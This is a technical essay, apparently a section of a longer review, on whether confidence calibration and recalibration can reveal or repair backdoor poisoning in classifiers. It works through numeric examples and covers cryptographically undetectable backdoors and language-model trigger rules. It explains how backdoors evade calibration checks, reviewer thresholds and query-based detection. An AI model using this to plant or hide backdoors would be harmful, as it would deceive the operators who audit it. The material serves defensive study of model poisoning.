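Guo and colleagues found that vector scaling did no better than temperature scaling and that its fitted scales were nearly the same for every class. They conclude that miscalibration is a simple, one-dimensional problem. But their networks were trained on unpoisoned data, and a backdoor may affect mainly the target class. Suppose a model has 90% confidence on every clean image. It predicts the target class for a tenth of the images and is right on 80% of those and 90% of the rest, so its overall accuracy is 89%. Temperature scaling lowers every confidence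 to 89% and the ECE falls to 0, but the model is still overconfident by 9 points on the target class. A method that adjusts each class separately could correct this, at the risk of changing some predictions.

### Clean and triggered inputs at the same temperature

To see what happens to the confidences, suppose a backdoored two-class model gives clean inputs a margin of 4 and triggered inputs a margin of 12 in favour of the target class.

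| Temperature | Confidence, clean inputs | Confidence, triggered inputs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | above 0.9999 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.998 | 0.117 |
| 5 | 0.690 | 0.917 | 0.227 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.769 | 0.170 |

At a temperature of 1, the model is so close to certain on inputs with and without the trigger that a confidence histogram would show both groups in the same bar. At a temperature of 2, the gap between their confidences is more than six times as wide. The gap is widest near a temperature of 5 and then shrinks as both confidences approach 0.5. The triggered inputs have the higher confidence at every temperature, so recalibration spreads the two groups apart without adding information about which inputs carry the trigger.

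After recalibration, a fixed confidence threshold treats clean and triggered inputs differently. If the operator accepts predictions with confidence above 0.9 and sends the rest to a reviewer, both kinds of input pass at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, every triggered input still passes but every clean input goes to the reviewer, so the review catches no attacks. The model is nonetheless calibrated on clean inputs if it is right on 88% of them.

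The example assumes a backdoor that produces much larger margins on triggered inputs than on clean ones. Attackers can avoid the larger margins by softening the labels of the poisoned examples, as Peng and colleagues did. Triggered inputs might then go to the reviewer first.

### A contaminated calibration set

We have assumed so far that the calibration set is clean. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, calibration and test sets come from the same distribution. But an operator who holds out part of a poisoned dataset for calibration gets a poisoned calibration set, and a set collected from a deployed system may include triggered inputs.

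Keep the margins of 4 and 12, and suppose that the model is right on 90% of clean inputs. On a clean calibration set, all margins are equal, so the fitted temperature is the one that makes confidence equal accuracy:

$$\sigma(4/T) = 0.9, \quad \text{so} \quad T = \frac{4}{\ln 9} \approx 1.82.$$

Now let 10% of the calibration set carry the trigger, and suppose that these examples have the attacker's labels. The model predicts the target class on all of them and the labels agree, so they count as correct predictions. The condition for the best temperature becomes

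$$0.9 \times 4\,\bigl(0.9 - \sigma(4/T)\bigr) + 0.1 \times 12\,\bigl(1 - \sigma(12/T)\bigr) = 0.$$

At $T = 1.82$, the confidence on triggered inputs is 0.9986, so the second term is only 0.0016. The fitted temperature moves from 1.820 to 1.816, which still rounds to 1.82.

If someone has instead given the same triggered examples their true labels, the model is wrong on all of them, and the 1 in the second term becomes a 0:

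$$0.9 \times 4\,\bigl(0.9 - \sigma(4/T)\bigr) - 0.1 \times 12\,\sigma(12/T) = 0.$$

At $T = 1.82$, the second term is now $-1.2$. The first term can balance it only if clean confidence drops far below 90%, and the solution is $T \approx 7.8$. Clean confidence is then 62.6%, so the model is underconfident by 27 points. Without recalibration it was overconfident by 8 points, so recalibrating with the correct labels makes the clean calibration error more than three times as large.

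The labels matter so much because the fit only compares predictions with labels. With the attacker's labels, a triggered example counts as a correct prediction with justified confidence, and small changes in temperature barely affect its loss. With the true label, it counts as an extremely confident mistake. At $T = 1.82$ its loss is 6.6, about 20 times the average loss on clean inputs, and the fit can reduce that loss only by lowering confidence on every input. Raising $T$ from 1.82 to 7.8 increases the average loss on clean inputs from 0.33 to 0.52 but lowers the average over the whole set from 0.95 to 0.64.

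Much smaller numbers of correctly labelled triggered examples can shift the temperature.

| Share of triggered examples with true labels | Fitted temperature | Clean confidence | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.82 | 90.0% | 90% |
| 1% | 2.11 | 87.0% | 90% |
| 5% | 3.68 | 74.8% | 90% |
| 10% | 7.8 | 62.6% | 90% |

Above about 21%, no finite temperature minimizes the NLL. It keeps falling as $T$ grows, so a search that stops at 10, like that of Wang, Feng and Zhang, would return 10.

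Examples from a clean-label attack would affect recalibration in the same way as examples with the attacker's labels, since their labels also agree with the model's predictions. True labels that contradict the model are more likely when the operator collects inputs from a running system and pays people to label them. An attacker could also submit triggered inputs to that system, so that correct labels from honest labellers spoil the calibration.

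These figures follow from the assumed margins, and real margins vary from input to input. The jump would be smaller if the model were less confident in its triggered predictions.

### Class-wise recalibration on the same examples

Methods that can change predictions may even disable the backdoor on the same contaminated set. Suppose the two classes are "stop" and "speed limit", and the calibration set holds 900 clean signs and 100 triggered stop signs with their true labels. The model classifies all 100 triggered signs as speed limits. It also classifies 450 clean signs as speed limits, 405 of them correctly.

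If the operator uses histogram binning with 15 equal-width bins, all 550 signs fall into the top bin for "speed limit". Of these, 405 (74%) really are speed-limit signs, so the recalibrated model still predicts "speed limit" for all 550, including the triggered ones. With bins of 100 signs each, the top bin holds only the 100 triggered signs. None of them is a speed-limit sign, so their new probability for "speed limit" is 0 and the model answers "stop". Isotonic regression cannot do this because its output cannot decrease as the model's score rises. It pools the triggered signs with the lower-scoring clean ones and gives 74% again.

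An operator who has 100 correctly labelled triggered signs has effectively already found the attack, and retraining would fix the model more reliably than recalibration. If the signs had the attacker's labels instead, recalibration would give the top bin a value of 1 and leave the backdoor intact.

### A calibration set with flipped labels

Recalibration behaves differently after label flipping because the poison shifts clean confidence directly. Suppose a two-class model trained without poisoning would be calibrated, with 98% accuracy and confidence on easy images and 70% on hard ones, and that half the images are easy. If the attacker flips 20% of the training labels at random and the model averages over them, its confidence falls to 78.8% on the easy images and 62% on the hard ones. Its predictions and accuracy don't change, so it is underconfident by about 19 and 8 points, and the ECE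 is 13.6%.

If the operator's calibration set comes from the same poisoned source as the training data, the model's confidence already matches the set's partly false labels, so the fitted temperature is 1 and recalibration changes nothing. On a calibration set with correct labels, the fitted temperature is about 0.42. This raises confidence to 95.7% on the easy images and 76.1% on the hard ones, and reduces the ECE to 4.2%. A single temperature cannot remove the rest of the error because averaging over false labels does not change confidence the way a temperature does. The easy images would need a temperature of about 0.34 and the hard ones about 0.58.

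False labels in the calibration set can also lower the confidence of a model whose training labels were clean. In the earlier example with a margin of 4 and 90% accuracy, flipping 10% of the calibration labels reduces the measured accuracy to 82%. The fitted temperature rises from 1.82 to 2.64, which leaves the model underconfident by 8 points. The same effect may explain part of the drop in confidence in Khan and Misri's runs.

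### Recalibrating after the Temperature Scaling Attack

In Lee and colleagues' attack on federated learning, malicious clients train at a different temperature from the one used later. To try to undo the attack, they applied temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning to the attacked models, with calibration sets of 10, 50, 100, 250 and 500 examples, and measured the signed ECE.

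Temperature scaling worked best but did not consistently restore calibration to the level of an unattacked model. The other three methods improved little as the calibration set grew, and in several cases they moved the signed ECE further from 0. Lee and colleagues conclude that recalibration alone is not a sufficient defence.

Temperature scaling fails against this attack, even though the attack works through temperature, because honest clients also train the model. If all clients trained at a temperature of 3, each logit would reach about 3 times its honest value, and dividing by 3 would undo the attack. But honest clients pull the logits back toward their honest values, so the logits are no longer a simple multiple of those values. The table extends the earlier two-class calculation, with a quarter of the clients malicious and a training temperature of 3, to three equally large groups of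 images.

| Accuracy on the group | Confidence after the attack | Temperature that would correct this group | Confidence after fitting one temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62.0% | 1.2 | 58.4% |
| 80% | 85.3% | 1.3 | 77.1% |
| 95% | 99.1% | 1.6 | 96.3% |

A single temperature of about 1.45 fits the three groups best. It cuts the ECE from 3.8% to 1.9% but leaves the model underconfident on two groups and overconfident on the third. This may explain why the repair is incomplete, and the explanation would apply even with unlimited calibration data.

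Small calibration sets make the fitted temperature noisy. If a model is right 90% of the time, it gets all of 10 calibration examples right in about 35% of draws. The NLL then keeps falling as the temperature approaches 0, so the recalibrated model gives nearly 100% confidence to every prediction. For a model with 68% accuracy, like those Lee and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the accuracy measured on 500 examples has a standard error of 2.1 points, which carries over to confidence through the fitted temperature. Wang, Feng and Zhang also got low ECEs from temperature scaling with small calibration sets, but their smallest sets for the image datasets had 1,000 images, and their models were unattacked. An operator with several thousand clean, representative examples might do better than the federated experiments suggest.

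Such data are hard to get in federated learning. Lee and colleagues point out that each client has only a small, unrepresentative dataset, and that the shared model keeps changing, so it would need repeated recalibration.

They also tested three rules that the server can use to discount suspicious updates during training, before any recalibration. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another, and MultiKrum keeps the updates closest to the majority. With either rule, accuracy dropped below about 50% and the attack still shifted confidence. FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes on a small trusted dataset. It preserved accuracy better and reduced the overconfidence from high training temperatures, but the models trained at low temperatures remained strongly underconfident.

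### Recalibrating against altered inputs

Obadinma and colleagues tested recalibration against a different threat, in which the attacker perturbs test images and leaves the model unchanged. They used their strongest attack, which raises confidence on wrong answers and lowers it on right ones. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Splines are a smooth alternative to binning, and compression scaling is the defence they propose.

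| Method | Accuracy | ECE before the attack | ECE after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 5.2% | 60.6% |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 3.4% | 64.3% |
| Splines | 87.6% | 2.0% | 68.1% |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 5.1% | 21.8% |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on undisturbed images but made no useful difference on disturbed ones. Across the other two datasets and the vision transformer, it left the ECE after the attack between 31% and 57%. The operator fits the temperature before the attack, on images the attacker has not touched. Even a temperature fitted on disturbed images would help only a little, because the attack makes the model more confident in its mistakes than in its correct answers, and with two classes no positive temperature can reverse that order.

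Compression scaling relies on the observation that an accurate classifier is usually right, so the attacks that most damage its calibration lower its confidence. The method divides the confidence range into equal bins and maps each to a higher, narrower range, choosing a temperature for each image that leaves the predicted class unchanged. It gave the lowest ECE after the attack in five of the six combinations of network and dataset. The low ECE is little evidence that the model's confidence is still useful, since a classifier that gave every image the same confidence could score 0 if that confidence matched its accuracy. Compression scaling would also be the wrong remedy for a model that poisoning had made overconfident, because it raises confidence.

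Recalibrating a poisoned model is more likely to work, because the shift in clean confidence is part of the model and also appears on a clean calibration set. On triggered inputs, the operator is in the same position as the defenders in Obadinma and colleagues' work. At the temperature of 1.82 from the clean calibration set, the two-class model is still 99.9% confident on triggered inputs, and if they all belong to the other class, all of its predictions on them are wrong.

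### Why smoothed models gain less from recalibration

Wang, Feng and Zhang argue that methods such as label smoothing, which keep a model from becoming overconfident during training, make the model harder to recalibrate afterwards. They trained a ResNet-32 on three image datasets and a small convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts, and averaged five runs for each setting.

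| Dataset | Ordinary labels, ECE before | Ordinary labels, ECE after | Fitted temperature | Smoothed labels, ECE before | Smoothed labels, ECE after | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3.03% | 0.72% | 1.82 | 1.84% | 1.35% | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43% | 0.95% | 2.51 | 2.72% | 2.54% | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53% | 1.35% | 2.19 | 2.27% | 1.37% | 1.04 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82% | 3.11% | 4.18 | 5.85% | 5.22% | 1.06 |

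Before temperature scaling, smoothed models were better calibrated than models trained on ordinary labels on all four datasets. After scaling, the models trained on ordinary labels were better calibrated on three datasets, and the two tied on CIFAR-100. Scaling changed the smoothed models very little because their fitted temperatures were all close to 1.

Smoothing brings average confidence into line with accuracy but removes information about which images are hard. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed model was overconfident on the images it was least confident about, even after temperature scaling.

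An invented two-class example shows how this limits recalibration. Half of the images are easy, with 98% accuracy, and half are hard, with 70%. A model trained on ordinary labels gives the easy images a margin of 8 and the hard ones a margin of 2, while a model trained on smoothed labels gives them margins of 2.4 and 1.6.

| | Ordinary labels, before | Ordinary labels, after | Smoothed labels, before | Smoothed labels, after |
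|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1 | 2.16 | 1 | 1.08 |
| Confidence, easy images | 99.97% | 97.6% | 91.7% | 90.3% |
| Confidence, hard images | 88.1% | 71.6% | 83.2% | 81.6% |
| ECE | 10.0% | 1.0% | 9.8% | 9.6% |

The two models have almost the same ECE before recalibration. The first is overconfident on both easy and hard images, so a single temperature corrects both. The second is underconfident on easy images and overconfident on hard ones, so any temperature change that improves calibration on one group worsens it on the other.

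The result has exceptions. Wang, Feng and Zhang also tested a penalty on large logits. On 20 Newsgroups, it lowered ECE after temperature scaling from 3.11% to 2.71%. With histogram binning instead of temperature scaling, ordinary and smoothed labels had nearly the same ECE on SVHN, 0.68% and 0.70%. They chose the strength of each method by its ECE on the test data before recalibration, so a developer who planned to recalibrate might choose weaker smoothing and lose less.

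Their main comparison does not include mixup, but Bouniot and colleagues' later results with a ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10 support the same conclusion, since the model trained without mixup had the lower ECE after temperature scaling. However, the 2023 work on overlapping classes describes data on which temperature scaling fails and training with mixup succeeds.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2022), found that most calibration methods, including mixup and label smoothing, are useless or harmful for catching errors by filtering out low-confidence predictions. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), extend the finding to most methods of estimating confidence. Neither paper tests how well smoothed models respond to recalibration, but a loss of information about which images are hard would explain both results.

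The training recipe still matters after recalibration when comparing a poisoned model with a control. In Wang, Feng and Zhang's CIFAR-10 runs, smoothing alone left a 1.6-point difference in ECE after temperature scaling. That is about three times the shift in clean confidence expected from a well-learned backdoor at a 10% poisoning rate.

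## Whether a calibration reading can show tampering

Someone checking a trained classifier for poisoning can run it on clean labelled images and compute every measure described so far. The results reveal tampering only if honest training would have given different ones. How useful they are therefore depends on how much honestly trained models differ and how rare poisoned models are.

### Signs and their innocent causes

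The most direct sign of tampering is an ECE outside the range of the control models. The Temperature Scaling Attack shifted ECE in this way, but the training recipe can do the same. Label smoothing raised the ECE of Struppek and colleagues' CelebA face recognizers from about 10% to 40% or more, and strong mixup or very long training also changes ECE. If the supplier used label smoothing and the control models were trained without it, the tester will flag an untampered model.

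Even among models trained with the right recipe, ECE can vary widely. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) reports an ECE of 2.15 ± 0.18% for a WideResNet and 3.75 ± 1.32% for a ResNet-50, both trained on CIFAR-10 with the ordinary loss. If the ± figures are standard deviations, a model with an ECE of 5% would be about 16 standard deviations above the WideResNet average but within one of the ResNet-50 average. The paper also reports that calibration error generally rose as the test images became more corrupted. A tester who photographs road signs in the rain may therefore find a large ECE in a model trained only on dry-weather photographs. Testing the controls on the same images removes most of this problem if their training data match the supplier's.

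An unusual fitted temperature is harder to interpret, because suitable temperatures vary widely among models that haven't been tampered with. The networks that Wang, Feng and Zhang trained on ordinary labels needed values from 1.82 to 4.18, and the developers of the model in *GateDrain* chose about 2.13. Values below 1 also occur. *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025) found that CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions, was underconfident without any training on the task. Dividing its logits by about 0.5 improved its ECE.

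A supplier may choose an extreme temperature on purpose. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes dividing the logits by a number far from 1 at test time, which can disrupt an attacker's search for inputs that fool the model. The tester would then fit an unusual temperature even though nobody had tampered with the training data. A contaminated calibration set can also produce an unusual fitted temperature.

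A supplier can easily erase this sign too by fitting a temperature before delivery. The tester's own fit then returns a value near 1, whatever temperature the network originally needed. *GateDrain* could recover the divisor only because the developers had shipped the uncalibrated logits along with the calibrated probabilities.

A calibration gap in a single class might point to the target class of a backdoor. But some classes are harder than others, and even an unpoisoned network may favour one class, as the benign network in *PSBD* did under dropout. Controls show which gaps come with the task. The tester checks every class, so each needs a stricter threshold. With ten classes, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per class keeps the total at about 5% but misses smaller gaps. If the model assigns 1,000 images to a class and is right on 90% of them, sampling error alone would hide a gap of less than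 about 2.7 points at that threshold.

Calibration error that remains after temperature scaling suggests that something other than a change of scale altered the logits, as in the federated attack. However, models that have not been tampered with also keep some error. In *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, the remaining error was 0.93% for the WideResNet and 1.41% for the ResNet-50, and smoothed models often keep more. The remaining error also depends on the training loss. A WideResNet trained on the Brier score had an ECE of 0.92%, and temperature scaling raised it to 1.88%. This can happen because the temperature is fitted to minimize the NLL, not the ECE.

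An overconfident model has a high ECE and needs a high temperature, so finding both is only slightly stronger evidence of tampering than finding one.

### A threshold from control models

Suppose that the control models have an average ECE of 1.56%, like the unattacked CIFAR-10 models of Lee and colleagues, and that the standard deviation between seeds is 0.59 points. A simple rule flags any model more than two standard deviations above the average, so the threshold is

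$$1.56 + 2 \times 0.59 = 2.74\%.$$

The table shows how often the rule flags a model, assuming that ECE is normally distributed and that poisoning changes its mean but not its spread.

| Average ECE | Shift from the controls | Share of models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.56% (controls) | 0 | 2% |
| 2.06% | 0.5 points | 12% |
| 3.24% | 1.7 points | 80% |
| 6.00% | 4.4 points | Nearly all |

The rule detects a shift to 6%, about the level the Temperature Scaling Attack reached at a training temperature of 2. It usually misses a shift of half a percentage point, the size expected from a well-learned backdoor at a 10% poisoning rate.

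For such a backdoor, even the 12% is probably too high. The derivation from missed triggers predicts lower confidence on clean inputs, and Lee and colleagues' unattacked models were slightly overconfident, with a signed ECE of −0.84 points. Lowering confidence by half a point would move the signed ECE to −0.34, so the ordinary ECE would more likely fall than rise. A rule that flags only a high ECE would then have almost no chance of detecting the backdoor.

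Testing the signed ECE in both directions hardly helps. Its standard deviation in those models was 1.05 points, so the accepted range is −2.94 to +1.26. The rule would flag about 7% of models with the half-point drop, compared with 5% of untampered ones.

The threshold is uncertain when there are few controls. If the average and standard deviation come from only five models, the two-standard-deviation rule flags about 7% of untampered models instead of 2%. To keep the rate at 2%, the tester has to set the threshold just over three standard deviations above the average, at a reading of about 3.4%. The shift to 6% would still be obvious, but the 1.7-point shift would usually go undetected.

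### The effect of rarity

A flagged model is not necessarily a poisoned one, and when poisoning is rare it usually isn't. Imagine a repository of 10,000 models, of which 100 are poisoned, and a test that flags 80% of poisoned models and 5% of honest ones. It flags 80 poisoned models and 495 honest ones, so the poisoned share of the flagged models is

$$\frac{80}{80 + 495} \approx 14\%.$$

With the controls above, a test this good requires a shift of about 1.5 points, three times the shift expected from the well-learned backdoor. The result also depends heavily on how common poisoning is.

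| Poisoned models in the repository | Poisoned share of flagged models |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94% |
| 1 in 10 | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% |

Nobody knows what share of models are poisoned, and the rate surely differs between a popular model from an established laboratory and an anonymous upload. A bank with a specific reason to distrust its supplier could reasonably assume a rate nearer the top of the table. If 1 in 100 models is poisoned, most flagged models would be poisoned only if the test flagged fewer than about 0.8% of unpoisoned models.

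A reading inside the range also lowers the chance that a model is poisoned by less than one percentage point, from 1% to about 0.2%, because the test passes 20 of the 100 poisoned models and 9,405 honest ones.

A second test helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. If a detector that searches for triggers had the same error rates as the first test, 72% of the models that both tests flagged would be poisoned. Measuring the ECE again on fresh images adds much less, because a clean model that is unusually overconfident after training will still be unusually overconfident on the new images.

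### Backdoors that clean outputs cannot reveal

A second obstacle, which better statistics cannot overcome, is that a malicious supplier can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient test based on queries can tell the backdoored version from the original. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

Their backdoor construction uses a digital signature scheme. The owner of a secret key can sign messages, and anyone can check a signature with the matching public key, but producing a valid signature without the secret key is computationally infeasible.

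1. The supplier trains a classifier honestly and adds a component that reads one part of every input as a message and another part as its signature.
2. If the signature is invalid, the model returns exactly what the honest classifier returns.
3. If it is valid, the model returns the answer written in the message.
4. To use the backdoor, the attacker writes the desired answer into an input and signs it. With signatures of $n$ bits, this changes at most $n + 1$ coordinates of the input.

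A clean image practically never contains a valid signature by chance. Goldwasser and colleagues first present a simpler version in which a secret checksum of $n$ bits replaces the signature, and a given input passes the check with probability $2^{-n}$. With 100 bits, this probability is less than one in $10^{30}$.

On a clean test set, the honest and the backdoored model therefore return identical outputs. The proof covers real-valued outputs as well as predicted labels, so the confidences are identical too. The ECE, signed ECE, Brier score, fitted temperature, gap in each class and error left after scaling are then also the same for both models. More test images don't help, because even a tester who can query both models has no efficient way to find an input on which they differ.

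The result rests on several assumptions:

- Secure signature schemes exist. This follows if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert, and much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.
- The tester has limited computing power. Formally, the test must run in polynomial time.
- The supplier controls the finished model, and not just some of its training examples.
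- The tester sees only outputs. The component that checks signatures is still in the network, and Goldwasser and colleagues make no effort to hide it from someone who inspects the weights.
- The test set contains no inputs that the attacker has signed.

For two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer of random features, a supplier can also hide the backdoor from a tester who has the weights and the training data. The supplier runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proofs for these networks rely on stronger assumptions about specific mathematical problems, and the networks are very different from those in ordinary use.

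### Extensions to modern networks

Two preprints from May 2026 try to extend this stronger guarantee to networks used in practice. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) alter the final layers of a trained image classifier. They add a weak signal along a secret direction that involves few of a layer's inputs, and cover it with random noise. They prove that telling the backdoored weights from weights with only the noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA detection, a statistical problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve in the relevant range.

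The proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the original model rather than a normally trained model, which matters for calibration. Under a condition on the classifier's margins, the noisy copy predicts the same labels as the original, but its confidences may differ. If the noise shifted confidence, the backdoored model and the noisy copy would both look unusual beside ordinary controls, and the proof does not rule this out. Choudhary and colleagues would count rejecting the noisy copy as a false alarm, since it has no trigger, but an operator may be content to reject both models.

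Their backdoored models also lost between 1.5 and 8.5 points of clean accuracy. If the noisy reference keeps the original's accuracy, as the proof requires, a tester who knows that accuracy could notice the larger losses on a clean test set. This does not contradict the theorem, because its guarantee holds in the limit of ever wider layers and real networks have a fixed width. However, three existing detectors did little better than guessing in their experiments.

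In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) backdoor a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. They strengthen a direction inside the network that already separates two classes, so that a trigger can push an image from one class to the other. They conjecture that the change is undetectable in practice. They also assume that the tester has no clean models and cannot train any, which rules out the controls that a calibration check needs.

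Comparison with controls would have shown a difference in several of these experiments. The ResNet-18 lost 0 to 9 points of clean accuracy, including drops from 94% to 89% in one CIFAR-10 case and from 93% to 84% on tissue images. Unless confidence fell by as much, the signed ECE also moved towards overconfidence. The vision transformer lost at most 3 points, and usually 1 or less. The main results include no calibration figures for either network.

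So neither preprint extends the signature construction's strongest feature, which is leaving outputs on clean inputs exactly the same. That construction already applies to any network if the tester can only query it.

### Ordinary poisoning

Most known attacks are much less sophisticated. An attacker who slips mislabelled pictures into a training set cannot install a signature checker and has to rely on the network to learn the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted through data poisoning would be detectable, because defences that analyse a network's internal representations can find traces of them.

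*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related limit on attackers. A training procedure that installs a trigger rule from labelled examples is a way of learning that rule, so poisoning cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples. If poisoning can install a rule, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rerun the procedure and recover the rule. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker could install an easily learned secret rule and the defender could recover it equally well, but neither succeeded with a cryptographically hard rule.

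Kaneko's theorem concerns recovering the trigger rule once the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs. It does not show how to detect a backdoor, a distinction Kaneko also draws, or suggest that calibration on clean inputs would reveal one. An ordinary backdoor may leave traces in the weights, or in the response to triggered inputs, while barely changing the model's confidence on clean inputs.

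Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, found that poisoning more images makes a backdoor easier to detect, while poisoning fewer makes it easier to remove. The earlier derivation implies something similar for calibration, since the share of false labels around clean inputs grows with the poisoning rate. A check on clean confidence should therefore work best against heavy or clumsy poisoning and attacks that target confidence itself.

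The argument for checking calibration anyway is that it takes only one pass over the test images, and an organization that trains many models by one recipe already has its controls. Someone who outsourced training for lack of computing power, like the user in *BadNets*, may be unable to train even one control. Lukas and Kerschbaum offer a substitute for such cases. They repair a copy of the suspect model with a small trusted dataset, equal to 1% of the training data on CIFAR-10, and compare how the original and the repaired copy respond to candidate triggers. A difference in calibration between the two would be hard to interpret, because retraining on a few hundred images probably changes confidence even in a model without a backdoor.

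Detectors that disturb the input rely on a much larger effect than a shift in clean ECE, but they test individual inputs, so they can't reveal a backdoor until a triggered input arrives. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *SCALE-UP* that multiplying every pixel value lowers a backdoored network's confidence on clean images but hardly changes it on triggered ones. Their detector uses only predicted labels, and flags an input if enough of its brightened copies get the same label as the original.

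### An order of checks

The cheapest checks, and those that can make later ones unnecessary, come first.

1. **Recipe and test data.** The tester asks the supplier about label smoothing, mixup, training length and any temperature fitted before delivery, and collects clean images with labels from a trusted source. Without a recipe or comparable models, the tester can say how well calibrated the model is on those images and can recalibrate it, but has no grounds for a statement about poisoning.
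2. **Accuracy against the controls, overall and by class.** A shortfall outside the controls' range means that the model differs from what the recipe normally produces. The cause may be poison, a bug or worse training data.
3. **Signed ECE and ECE, in both directions.** If both lie inside the range, the tester can rule out a large shift but not a small one. With the spread of Lee and colleagues' signed ECE, a shift has to reach about 3 points before the test catches it 80% of the time. The tester should report that figure with the result, and should not call the model clean.
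4. **Fitted temperature, leftover error and class gaps.** The tester fits the temperature on one part of the clean data and measures the leftover error on another, for the controls too. A gap in one class that passes the stricter threshold gives a candidate target class, which narrows a search for triggers.
5. **Innocent explanations.** If a reading is outside the range, the tester retrains the controls with any smoothing or mixup that the supplier had not mentioned, and checks the test labels. If the difference remains, the tester can say that the supplier's account of the training does not explain the model's confidence. That justifies a search for triggers, an inspection of the weights or retraining on trusted data.

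Showing that someone poisoned a model requires evidence other than calibration, such as altered training examples or a working trigger. A trigger also needs to be tested on an unmodified model, because it may work there too. One of Eggen and colleagues' triggers made their backdoored vision transformer classify 95% of car images as trucks, but it also fooled the unmodified network on 91%.
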